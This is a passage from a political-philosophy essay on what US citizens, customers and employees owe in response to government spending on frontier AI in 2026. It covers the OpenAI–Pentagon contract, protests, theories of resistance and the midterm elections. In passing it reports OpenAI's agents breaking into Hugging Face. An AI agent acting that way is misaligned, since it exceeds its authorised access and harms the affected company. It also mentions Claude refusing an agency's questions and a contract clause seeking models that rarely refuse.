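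The surveillance terms did become stricter. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The second bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including tracking people with data bought from commercial brokers. That addition matters because the Pentagon has bought such data on Americans for years, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

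Critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies have long held that they may lawfully collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, and a former Pentagon official called the qualification a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political fund that gets some of its money from Anthropic, told The Intercept that he doubted the promise about the NSA was in the contract at all. OpenAI could have settled that question by publishing the contract, but it released only excerpts.

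### What came out afterwards

The Intercept sued the Pentagon and obtained contract papers that made the excerpts look less reassuring. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the clause comes from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the executed contract, retracted this a few hours later, and said days later that it was not the final version. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading,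 but the Pentagon blacked out all its text.

The denials may be true, but checking them requires the final contract. When The Intercept published its article, the government had promised to supply the correct document but had not said when. The released papers also show how closely the companies and the military work together. Biddle reported that all four of the 2025 awards contain an "information sharing" provision under which the companies and the military give each other data.

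Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk under two different laws on 3 March. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C.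 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the court probably would.

If the ruling stands, it weakens any campaign that works through suppliers. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and that doing so was lawful, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). So a company that does what protesters ask may lose its business with the Pentagon and some of its business with Pentagon contractors, while a competitor takes over the work.

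The spending continued anyway. In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced its eight agreements for classified networks, including one with Google. In July, Warren (2026), a senator from Massachusetts, complained to the Pentagon that it had released almost no information about the terms. OpenAI restated its three bans that month, including one on high-stakes automated decisions, and in November it hired a former Army secretary to advise it on national security.

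### What the protesters objected to

Nobody seems to have surveyed the crowd outside OpenAI's offices, so the only evidence of its motives is what some protesters told reporters. Perrin Milliken told Farrell that the government had no right to so much private information, and told Business Insider that data centers take water from communities and raise their electricity bills. Another protester thought AI was destroying journalism and art. A tech worker at their first protest objected to "legal mass surveillance technology". The employees who signed the letter objected to surveillance and autonomous killing. Hardly any of the reported objections concerned a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

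The boycott may have done nothing to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe, because many people who deleted ChatGPT switched to Claude, which is made by another frontier developer. Switching made sense for someone worried about surveillance, since Anthropic had given up a contract over it. But someone who thinks frontier developers are racing toward disaster would still be supporting one of them.

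A boycott could aim at the danger itself. In September, Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the public should boycott the whole technology because its makers admit they are doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous without public consent". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, doesn't much fear human extinction, but his boycott would still suit someone who does. It asks people to give up far more than one app, though.

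### Young's social connection model

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility that fits customers and employees as well as citizens. She had sweatshops in mind. Suppose a student buys a cheap shirt sewn in a factory with locked fire exits. The student did nothing illegal, the shop bought from a wholesaler, and the factory owner says he would lose his orders if he paid for safer working conditions. A court might find the factory owner guilty, but if it jailed him, the orders would go to another factory like his.

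Young's social connection model starts from the process instead of the culprit:

1. Some injustices come about because many people act in ordinary ways under rules that most of them accept.
2. Everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares responsibility for the injustice, even if they are not to blame.
3. This responsibility looks forward. It is a responsibility to change the process so that it stops producing the injustice, and the past matters mainly because it shows how the process works.
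4. People can discharge it only together with others, because nobody can change the process alone.

Frontier AI spending only partly fits this description. Particular officials signed the contracts and particular executives accepted them, so if the spending is wrong, we can blame them. Young never meant her model to replace blame where there is someone to blame. But the events of 27 February resemble the sweatshop case, because one supplier refused the terms and another replaced it within hours. As long as several companies can do the work and the Pentagon can pick the most willing, one company's refusal changes who gets the contract and perhaps little else. A citizen who wants a different result has to change the rules the companies compete under, for instance through a law that applies to all of them.

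### An employee, a customer and a taxpayer

Not everyone connected to an injustice has to do the same things about it. Young names four considerations: how much power a person has over the process behind it, how much privilege they get from that process, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how able they are to act collectively. By these considerations, an OpenAI employee, someone who pays for ChatGPT, and a taxpayer who has never used it have different responsibilities.

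| | Employee | Paying customer | Taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can refuse the work, question managers or resign | Can withdraw 240 dollars a year | Can vote and write to Congress |
| Privilege | A salary and perhaps shares in the company | A useful tool with easy substitutes | Whatever security the contract provides |
| Interest | Shares the risk, but gains if the company grows | Shares the risk and would lose little | Shares the risk and would lose little |
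| Collective ability | Colleagues who have already organized | A boycott to join | Parties, unions and churches, mostly busy with other things |

The employee has the most to do. An engineer who helps adapt models for the military can ask to see the contract, and can refuse along with colleagues whom OpenAI would struggle to replace. But using this power and collective ability can conflict with wanting no part in the work. OpenAI's hardware lead resigned in protest, which drew attention to the deal but removed a critic from inside the company. On Young's model, resigning isn't automatically better than staying, since someone who stays and organizes fifty colleagues may do more. Someone who stays and says nothing has only the excuse that they might speak up later, and Weizsäcker's career in the German foreign ministry shows that a person can keep making that excuse for a long time.

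A protester who marches against the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI but pays for ChatGPT supports the company far more as a customer than as a taxpayer. A Plus subscription costs 20 dollars a month. Divided among all US residents, the roughly two million dollars on record under OpenAI's 2025 award comes to a little over half a cent each. Over a year, the subscriber therefore gives OpenAI about 40,000 times as much, and does so voluntarily, though some of that money only covers the cost of running the service.

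She can stop being a customer this afternoon, so this connection is easy to end. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, says a few cancellations rarely sway a company, but enough of them can put real pressure on it. A customer who cancels without telling anyone has done something, but not much of what Young asks for. If she also writes to OpenAI to explain why and persuades her office to switch, she is acting with others.

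None of this depends on being American. A software developer in Singapore cancelled his subscription over Brockman's donation. On Miller's or Stilz's account, he owes nothing for what the Pentagon does, because he isn't a member of the state that does it. But on Young's account, a subscriber in Singapore who keeps paying has some responsibility, because his money supports the supplier.

The taxpayer has the weakest position of the three, but she can work on rules that would bind every supplier. Cancelling a subscription or signing a letter to one company doesn't do that. She also has potential allies beyond the few groups now active. An NBC poll in March found that 57 percent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Those voters don't necessarily oppose the contracts, but a campaigner could start with them.

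### Rafanelli's case against starting from the state

The political theorist Lucia Rafanelli thinks Pasternak and Lawford-Smith would both do better to begin with Young. Both ask who belongs to the group that acts when a state acts. In her view, Pasternak counts too many people as makers of state policy, while Lawford-Smith gives too little attention to the responsibilities of people who are not to blame.

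Rafanelli argues against Pasternak by imagining Claudia, an American who opposes President Trump's proposed ban on Muslim immigrants. Claudia marches every day and writes to Congress. She accepts her part in the state only on the condition that it doesn't pass the ban. If it does, she will want to renounce her membership, though she may stay for practical reasons. Pasternak would apparently consider her an author of the ban because she had participated willingly until then. Rafanelli objects that Claudia took part in order to stop it. A second citizen, Thanh, accepts his government's secret security procedures because he assumes they respect basic rights. He withdraws his support when he learns that the government has been spying on everyone. Rafanelli thinks he never endorsed a state that would do that.

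Thanh's case is relevant to the blacked-out pages. A dissenter might have accepted that military contracts contain secrets, assuming that the models would keep their safeguards. If the final agreement turned out to call for models that rarely refuse, she could say that she had never agreed to that.

These examples help fewer dissenters than they seem to. Claudia rejects her part in the state once it passes the ban, whereas the protester still wants to belong to hers. Dissenters can also easily claim such conditions afterwards. But Claudia's daily marches are decent evidence that she meant hers, and Pasternak's theory has no way to take that evidence into account.

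Rafanelli's reply to Lawford-Smith is stronger. Lawford-Smith describes Arapeta, a New Zealander who votes and canvasses for the Green Party, and denies that this makes Arapeta complicit in any wrong the party might do in office, because no single supporter makes the difference. Rafanelli answers that a contribution can be real without being decisive. That must be right, because otherwise nobody would have contributed to electing a government that won by a million votes. The same point also explains how the taxpayer's half cent can connect her to the contracts.

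Her best argument is that people can be responsible for helping to prevent a wrong they didn't commit. If John mugs someone, he alone should compensate the victim. But it would be strange to conclude that only muggers have to reduce mugging, since many other people can help provide the schools and jobs that make it less common. Likewise, citizens who want to prevent the next dangerous contract don't first need to establish who authored the last one. Rafanelli thinks Claudia and Thanh probably do have a responsibility to help repeal the policies they never endorsed. The dispute about authorship therefore matters more for deciding who should pay compensation after a disaster than for deciding what a dissenter should do beforehand. Young's model offers little help in dividing that compensation, and Collins's weights are more useful.

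### Does so open a duty tell anyone what to do?

The obvious objection to Young's model is that nearly everyone is connected to nearly every large injustice. The employee, the customer and the taxpayer also wear clothes, burn fuel and eat food that other people picked. If each connection brings a responsibility, and each person can decide how to meet it, the model may leave people doing what they would have done anyway.

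Later writers have tried to define political responsibility more precisely, mostly by examining power. The political scientist Marin argues that our positions inside unjust structures give us particular powers to transform them, and that our responsibilities should depend on those powers. An engineer working on models for the Pentagon can then see where to begin, because only she and her colleagues can change certain things about those models. According to *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024), Maeve McKeown also uses an account of power to clarify the limits of political responsibility. Focusing on power helps less with the taxpayer, who has hardly any power that 200 million other adults don't also have.

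An open duty can still be broken. A son who has a duty to keep in touch with his elderly mother doesn't have to phone at a set time, but he has failed in that duty if he hasn't called in three years. Likewise, if the spending is wrong, the vagueness of the opposition voter's responsibility doesn't excuse his having done nothing since November 2024. He could say that he has spent his evenings campaigning for safer factories instead. It is hard to fault him for that under Young's model, which doesn't rank one injustice above another. A critic who expects a catastrophe will think that opposing the AI spending should come first, but she needs an argument about the size of the risk to show it.

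Young's model is vaguest about where the duty stops. Suppose a customer has cancelled her subscription, told OpenAI why and persuaded two friends to cancel too. The model's four considerations imply that an engineer at the company should do more than she does, but they don't determine whether she has done enough or must also spend her Saturdays protesting outside OpenAI's offices.

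## The marches of autumn 2026: how much protest can be demanded?

In the autumn of 2026, groups that want to slow or stop AI development held rallies, most of them small, in dozens of cities. Someone who had already cancelled her ChatGPT subscription might have wondered whether she should give up her Saturdays too. If opponents of the government's AI spending have a duty to protest, it matters whether attending rallies like these fulfils it, whether it could ever require them to break the law, and how many hours it can demand.

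### What the protesters asked for

The most confrontational protest came on 10 August, when more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the organizers were the climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, which had rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in March. After two hours the police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The students' signs accused OpenAI of buying a senator, and the wider campaign called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Common Dreams (2026) mentioned OpenAI's Pentagon award as background, but the students don't seem to have asked the government to cancel it.

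On Tuesday 20 October, people walked out of classes and jobs to demand that the country "Freeze AI Now". The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and civil rights and union leaders had launched in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office and rallies across 50 cities and campuses. Nobody seems to have published a national total. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* reported that the protesters wanted a freeze until the public has a voice in how AI develops, a share in its economic benefits, and protection from catastrophic risks. Local groups added their own concerns. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reported that students in Tallahassee talked about surveillance. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence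 freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a Denver organizer said he wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers. Congress doesn't appear to have responded.

The marches on Saturday 14 November had a narrower aim. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported about 150 marchers in San Francisco and 100 in Paris, with rallies in some twenty cities. One marcher, a former software engineer, told AFP that only a treaty would work, because OpenAI gets ahead if Anthropic alone slows down, and China gets ahead if the United States alone does (Zougla.gr, 2026).

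Trump and Xi met five days later and announced no such treaty. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. There is little reason to credit the marchers with any of this, since earlier meetings had already produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

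In London the following weekend, protesters walked from the BBC to Downing Street to ask the British government for stricter AI regulation. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak said Pause AI UK, which wants a pause in advanced AI development, organized the march. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of marchers. *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, in the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня, reported about a thousand, citing the state news agency TASS. Downing Street doesn't seem to have replied.

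None of these four protests made public spending on AI a main demand. The closest thing to a protest about spending that autumn came on 11 November, when parents and students rallied in New York and six other cities against Google's AI in classrooms, as Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reported. School districts are public buyers, and many had bought Google's laptops during the pandemic. A week before the rallies, Google had announced that it would switch its AI tools off for school systems unless administrators turned them on. The rallies therefore can't have caused that change, though earlier complaints may have.

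Someone who marches for a freeze is also opposing the Pentagon's contracts if her worry is that public money speeds up a dangerous race, because a freeze would stop the race whoever was paying for it. But a freeze on developing new models would leave the military free to use the ones it already has. If she is worried about a model choosing targets, she would therefore do better to tell Congress so, and the agreement Trump and Xi reportedly made is closer to what she wants than the treaty the marchers asked for.

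### Delmas: reasons to obey can be reasons to resist

Philosophers have more often asked why people should obey the law than when they must resist it. In her 2018 book *A Duty to Resist*, Candice Delmas argues that each of four standard reasons for obeying the law also explains when people must resist it.

1. Fairness. By the fair-play principle, people who benefit from everyone else's obedience should obey too. But if the arrangement exploits some people, anyone who goes along with it and keeps the benefits is taking advantage of them. Fairness then requires her to stop going along.
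2. Justice. We should support just institutions, and we should help to create them where they don't yet exist. If a law stands in the way, the second half of this duty may require breaking it.
3. Aid to others. We should rescue people from serious danger when we can do so at reasonable cost. Some philosophers think this is why we must obey, since a functioning state rescues everyone from lawlessness. But states also put people in danger. A farmer who illegally shelters migrants on a freezing night acts on the same duty.
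4. Dignity. Members of a political community owe one another equal respect. When the state degrades some of them, the others have a duty to resist, and so do the victims, for the sake of their own dignity.

Delmas thinks lawful protest will often be enough, but that these duties sometimes require civil disobedience. She also defends some "uncivil" resistance, such as secret leaks, as long as those who resist take other people's interests seriously.

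Her argument shifts the burden onto people who think they have done their part just by obeying the law. How far it applies to frontier AI spending depends on which of the four principles one uses. Dignity is the hardest to apply, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone alike and nobody is being singled out as inferior. Fairness fits better, since Americans get whatever security the contracts provide while people in Lagos share the risk and have no vote. Aid to others looks strongest, given how many lives are at stake, but a rescuer needs to know that someone is in danger and that her plan will help. Opponents of AI spending are less sure of both than someone who finds the migrant freezing in the snow and can warm him in a barn.

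Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher of 69, acted on reasoning much like Delmas's third principle. In February 2025 she and other members of StopAI chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. She argued in court that she had to do it to prevent a catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for the defense, but the jury convicted her, and in August 2026 she began a seven-day jail sentence. She is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. The police had told the group they could keep protesting if they moved a short distance to the public sidewalk. The protesters therefore didn't need the chain to be heard, though it added some disruption and a good deal of publicity. To derive a duty to chain the doors from Delmas's principles, one would have to show that the extra disruption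 was likely to make people safer.

### What the losers of a vote owe

The opposing view starts from the fact that citizens disagree about what is just. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that everyone's judgment is fallible and biased toward their own interests, so treating people publicly as equals means giving each of them an equal say. On his view, someone who loses a fair vote and then disobeys puts her own judgment above everyone else's. She should comply unless the majority has taken away basic liberties or somebody's right to vote.

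A defender of this view can say that dissenters owe lawful opposition as well as obedience, because a losing side that keeps arguing gives the majority a chance to notice its mistakes. The protester can march every week and still comply, while only occupying the lobby and chaining the doors conflict with the view.

An opponent of the contracts might reply that she never lost a vote on them. Congress funds the Pentagon, but it didn't vote on the four awards individually. StopAI went further and claimed to speak for the majority. A 2024 forum post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, and accuses the government of disregarding the will of the people. These complaints are fair, and they weaken the charge that the people who chained the doors were overruling their fellow citizens. But they also count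 against the tactic, because the obvious remedy for the lack of a vote is to demand one, and a group with 63 percent of the public behind it ought to be able to win that vote without chaining doors.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allowed more than Christiano's argument does. He thought civil disobedience could be justified in a nearly just society, but mainly against clear and serious violations of equal liberty, and only after normal appeals had failed. The case against AI spending isn't clear in his sense, because well-informed people still disagree about how large the risk is.

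### If the dissenters are wrong about the risk

A dissenter has to act before she knows whether the spending is wrong. If she turns out to be mistaken, marching will have taken up her afternoon and delayed some traffic, while shutting down an office will have made other people bear the consequences of her mistake.

People who think the opposite can also use her reasoning. Suppose someone believes that a pause would hand China a decisive military advantage, or delay cures that would save millions. If sincerely expecting a catastrophe is enough to justify blocking a doorway, that person may chain the doors of Pause AI. In its post, StopAI hoped that winning in court with a necessity defence would let activists block AI offices "to our heart's content". If people on every side could do this, the rule would mostly favour the most alarmed.

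None of this excuses doing nothing. A tenant who smells gas in the hallway should call the gas company even though it is probably someone's stove. She shouldn't break down her neighbor's door over a faint whiff, although she might if the smell became overpowering and nobody came. A dissenter who sees only a modest chance of a serious catastrophe has reason enough to write, march and vote. She needs much more confidence to justify imposing burdens on others, and she should first read the best arguments from people who disagree with her. Unlawful protest may be permissible at present, but it is hard to show that she is obliged to take part.

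### How many hours?

Suppose protesters want a law that makes Congress vote separately on every large AI award, and getting it passed would take a million hours of marching, phoning and organizing over one year. A hundred thousand citizens owe equal shares of this work, or ten hours each, but only 5,000 do any of it.

| What each participant owes | Hours each | Total from 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
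| A fair share and no more | 10 | 50,000 |
| Enough to fill the whole gap | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| As much as does good at reasonable cost | 60 on average | 300,000 |

In his 2000 book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy defends a limit like the one in the first row. He was writing about the duty to help people in general, and he held that I shouldn't have to sacrifice more for it than I would if everyone complied. If the 95,000 shirk, the wrong is theirs, and it seems unfair for my working week to get longer because of it.

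Anja Karnein replies in a 2014 article, *Putting Fairness in Its Place*, that the 5,000 do have a grievance, but it is against the people who stayed at home. The people in danger did nothing unfair and need help just as much as before. She seems to be right. If two people are pulling a third out of a river and one lets go, the other may not let go just because he has done half the pulling.

That doesn't take us all the way to 200 hours, which is about four hours a week for a year. Some people could manage that, but others would lose their jobs. Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* contains two relevant principles. The more demanding one requires us to keep giving until we would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance, which might mean giving nearly everything to prevent a catastrophe. The milder one lets us stop when we would have to sacrifice anything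 morally significant. The third row uses a standard somewhere between the two, and the average of 60 hours covers a wide range.

The condition "as much as does good" matters as much as the burden on participants. If each hour of campaigning makes the law slightly more likely, then 300,000 hours are worth having. If nothing happens until the campaign reaches close to a million hours, 5,000 people could wear themselves out for a year and achieve nothing, and it would be odd to say they had to. They would do better to find more people. If each spends 20 hours beyond the fair share on marches, they add 100,000 hours. If each instead spends those 20 hours persuading friends and colleagues, and brings in three people who do ten hours each, they add 150,000. So a participant who has done her fair share may owe more when others do nothing, but she mainly owes an effort to get them to start.

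### When an hour costs more than an hour

Ten hours of protest is a far greater burden for some people than for others. The October walkouts took place on a Tuesday, when a salaried engineer could take a long lunch but a warehouse worker would have lost pay and perhaps a shift the following week. A woman with chronic fatigue may spend three days in bed after one afternoon on her feet. A man who looks after his mother would have to pay someone to sit with her. If citizens only have to protest until the burden becomes unreasonable, these people reach that limit sooner, and some of them have no duty to march at all.

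Often, though, their circumstances change what they should do more than how much they should do. The woman with chronic fatigue can write to her senator from bed, and the man caring for his mother can make phone calls in the evening. If the duty were only to march, they would be completely exempt, but they can usually meet at least part of a duty to help with the campaign.

Immigration status affects the risk of protesting as well as the burden. In 2025 the US government arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, and tried to deport him without charging him with a crime. A permanent resident therefore has good reason to hesitate before joining a lawful protest, and much better reason to stay away from a lobby where the police are about to arrest people for unlawful entry. On theories that tie the duty to citizenship, she may not owe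 anything. Her husband, who is a citizen, can't be deported for marching, but if she depends on his income or he fears drawing attention to the household, her status makes protest a greater burden for him too.

Real exemptions make everyone else's share larger. If 20,000 of the 100,000 citizens can do nothing, the others' fair share rises from ten hours to twelve and a half. It would be petty to resent this, since the 20,000 aren't shirking. But the non-voter who didn't bother to vote in 2024 and can't be bothered to act now gets no reduction.

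### Does protest work?

If citizens have a duty to do what is effective, they need some evidence about what works. This evidence is hard to get because big rallies tend to happen where people already agree with the protesters. A town may have both a large march and a sympathetic congresswoman because its residents already opposed the spending, not because the march persuaded her.

*Do Political Protests Matter?*, a 2013 paper by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held its first big rallies, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people across the country. The researchers compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with dry counties where rain had been equally likely. Since the rain fell more or less by chance, later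 differences between the two groups probably came from the rallies. In dry counties more people turned out, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. An early draft estimated that each additional protester produced seven to fourteen more Republican votes.

If that estimate is roughly right, "my being there makes no difference" is a poor excuse for staying home. But the Tea Party had sympathetic television coverage and a major party ready to take up its cause. The effect also seems to have come largely from people joining local groups and talking to their neighbors after the rally, so a citizen who marches once and goes home may be skipping the part that worked. Because rain falls on whole regions at a time, neighboring counties don't provide fully independent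 evidence, though the researchers checked that rain on other days didn't produce similar results.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Wasow compared similar counties near and not near protests, and studied newspapers, speeches in Congress and opinion polls. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent near nonviolent protests. Peaceful protest drew the most sympathetic attention when police or vigilantes attacked it, while violence by protesters shifted news coverage toward crime and disorder. To estimate the effect of that violence on the 1968 election, Wasow also used rain, which kept some people off the streets in the days after Martin Luther King's murder. He found that violent protests likely moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to have tipped the election to Richard Nixon.

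So anyone with a duty to protest effectively also has a duty to avoid tactics that help the other side. Wasow's results count heavily against violence, but they don't settle how to judge the students in OpenAI's lobby, who were peaceful. Their arrest may have won them some sympathy, but it was much milder than the police dogs and fire hoses used in Birmingham. White Americans' reactions to Black protesters in the 1960s may also be a poor guide to how people now react to students with a banner about AI. Campaigners disagree about direct action. *Pull the plug*, a press report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, describes a British group that favors it and adds that other AI campaigns have rejected it.

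Nobody seems to have published a comparably designed study of AI protests. Most of the available evidence is attendance counts. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the group's protests double in size every seven months. Attendance in London roughly fits that claim. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak of a march in February. At that rate, a march in late November would draw about 730, which is between the "hundreds" and the thousand that reporters counted. Attendance in San Francisco didn't follow the same pattern. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives nearly 200 marchers in March, by Trazzi's own count, and about 400 in July. Only dozens came in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and about 150 in November, although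 by then the group was holding rallies in many other cities on the same day.

Growth would show at most that protests attract protesters, and even that is uncertain. According to the report about direct action, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, then jumped to 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI held protests that week, but most of the new volunteers probably signed up because of the news. If so, the best time to march is just after something has gone wrong, when many people are newly worried and looking for something to join.

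With evidence this thin, someone who owes only what is effective can't be confident either way about whether she owes a march. Giving up a Saturday is a small sacrifice for a reasonable chance of helping, but that reason gets weaker each time she relies on it. If the next march in San Francisco again draws 150 people and nobody in Congress notices, she should probably spend her remaining hours talking to the staff of the committee that writes the defense budget, or to a few of the 95,000 people who have done nothing yet.

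## The 2026 United States elections: what non-voters and opposition voters owe

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, eleven days before the march in San Francisco. Congress can cut off the Pentagon's money, and voting takes most people less time than marching. Assuming the elections had something to do with the AI spending, an opponent of the spending who stayed home seems to have skipped the easiest part of his duty, and one who voted for the winning side might think he had finished his.

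### Bores, the super PACs and the results

The race most directly about AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, spent money on opposite sides of his campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, and its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

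Leading the Future thus defeated a candidate it opposed, but the winner was not an ally. It also lost funding over the race. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected to what it had done to Bores.

The two networks' win rates are misleading. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found a few days before the election that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where it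 spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate, but a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" defeated her.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI money was spent, and found that the side it was meant to help lost nine. One of the few wins was by Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law and had Public First's support. Most of the money came from the crypto industry, so it is hard to tell from this count how voters respond to AI money in particular.

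Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped them in key races.

### What voters decided about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but that opinion did not necessarily decide their votes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. However, 55 percent of voters in Ohio and 57 percent in Texas called it a crucial or major factor. These findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors and still base their vote on another, such as grocery prices.

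Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The Cato Institute noted that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or required local approval. People voted for these measures because they worried about their electricity bills, their water or the view from their homes, as well as about AI itself. A resident who hoped to slow the technology down may have achieved little, because a company can build elsewhere. Google has since announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia.

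Regulation was an issue in some races for Congress. Rutinel won in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI law, also won his race. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency to regulate AI. But regulating a company and buying from it are separate decisions. A member of Congress could require developers to pass strict safety tests and then vote to buy everything that passed. Another could oppose all Pentagon purchases of AI and see no need for new laws.

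Federal AI spending was hardly on the ballot. No local measure could have settled it, and the two networks were fighting over regulation rather than spending. Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' ads largely avoided the subject of AI, so few voters would have learned even about the regulation fight from them. A voter who wanted to know whether a candidate supported the Pentagon's contracts would have had to ask.

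### Maskivker and Brennan on staying home

Philosophers disagree about whether citizens have a moral duty to vote. The political theorist Julia Maskivker argues in *The Duty to Vote* (2019) that they do, for the same reason that a passerby has to help someone who has collapsed in the street.

1. We have a duty to help people in serious need when we can do so at reasonable cost.
2. Bad governments do enormous harm, and elections are one of the best means of getting rid of them.
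3. Voting costs most citizens very little.
4. No one can remove a government alone, but a person can have a duty to do their part in a rescue that takes many people.
5. Citizens therefore have a duty to vote, and to take enough care to distinguish a decent government from a bad one.

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan denies that citizens have a duty to vote. He thinks people can serve the common good in many ways, and that someone who repairs cars honestly or raises children well may do more for her neighbors than she could by voting. But he argues that people should stay home unless they have good reason to believe their vote will serve the common good. He compares bad voting to pollution. One car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference, but he thinks people shouldn't take part in something collectively harmful when they could easily avoid it.

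This looks inconsistent, because if my vote is too small to matter when I vote well, it is also too small to matter when I vote badly. Brennan can answer that the two duties differ in how much choice they leave. I can do good in many ways, so nobody can insist that I do it by voting, but I can avoid joining in bad voting only by not voting badly. That is a fair answer for someone who spends her time on other good works. It is less convincing when the danger comes from the government, because an honest mechanic's work does not affect what the Pentagon buys.

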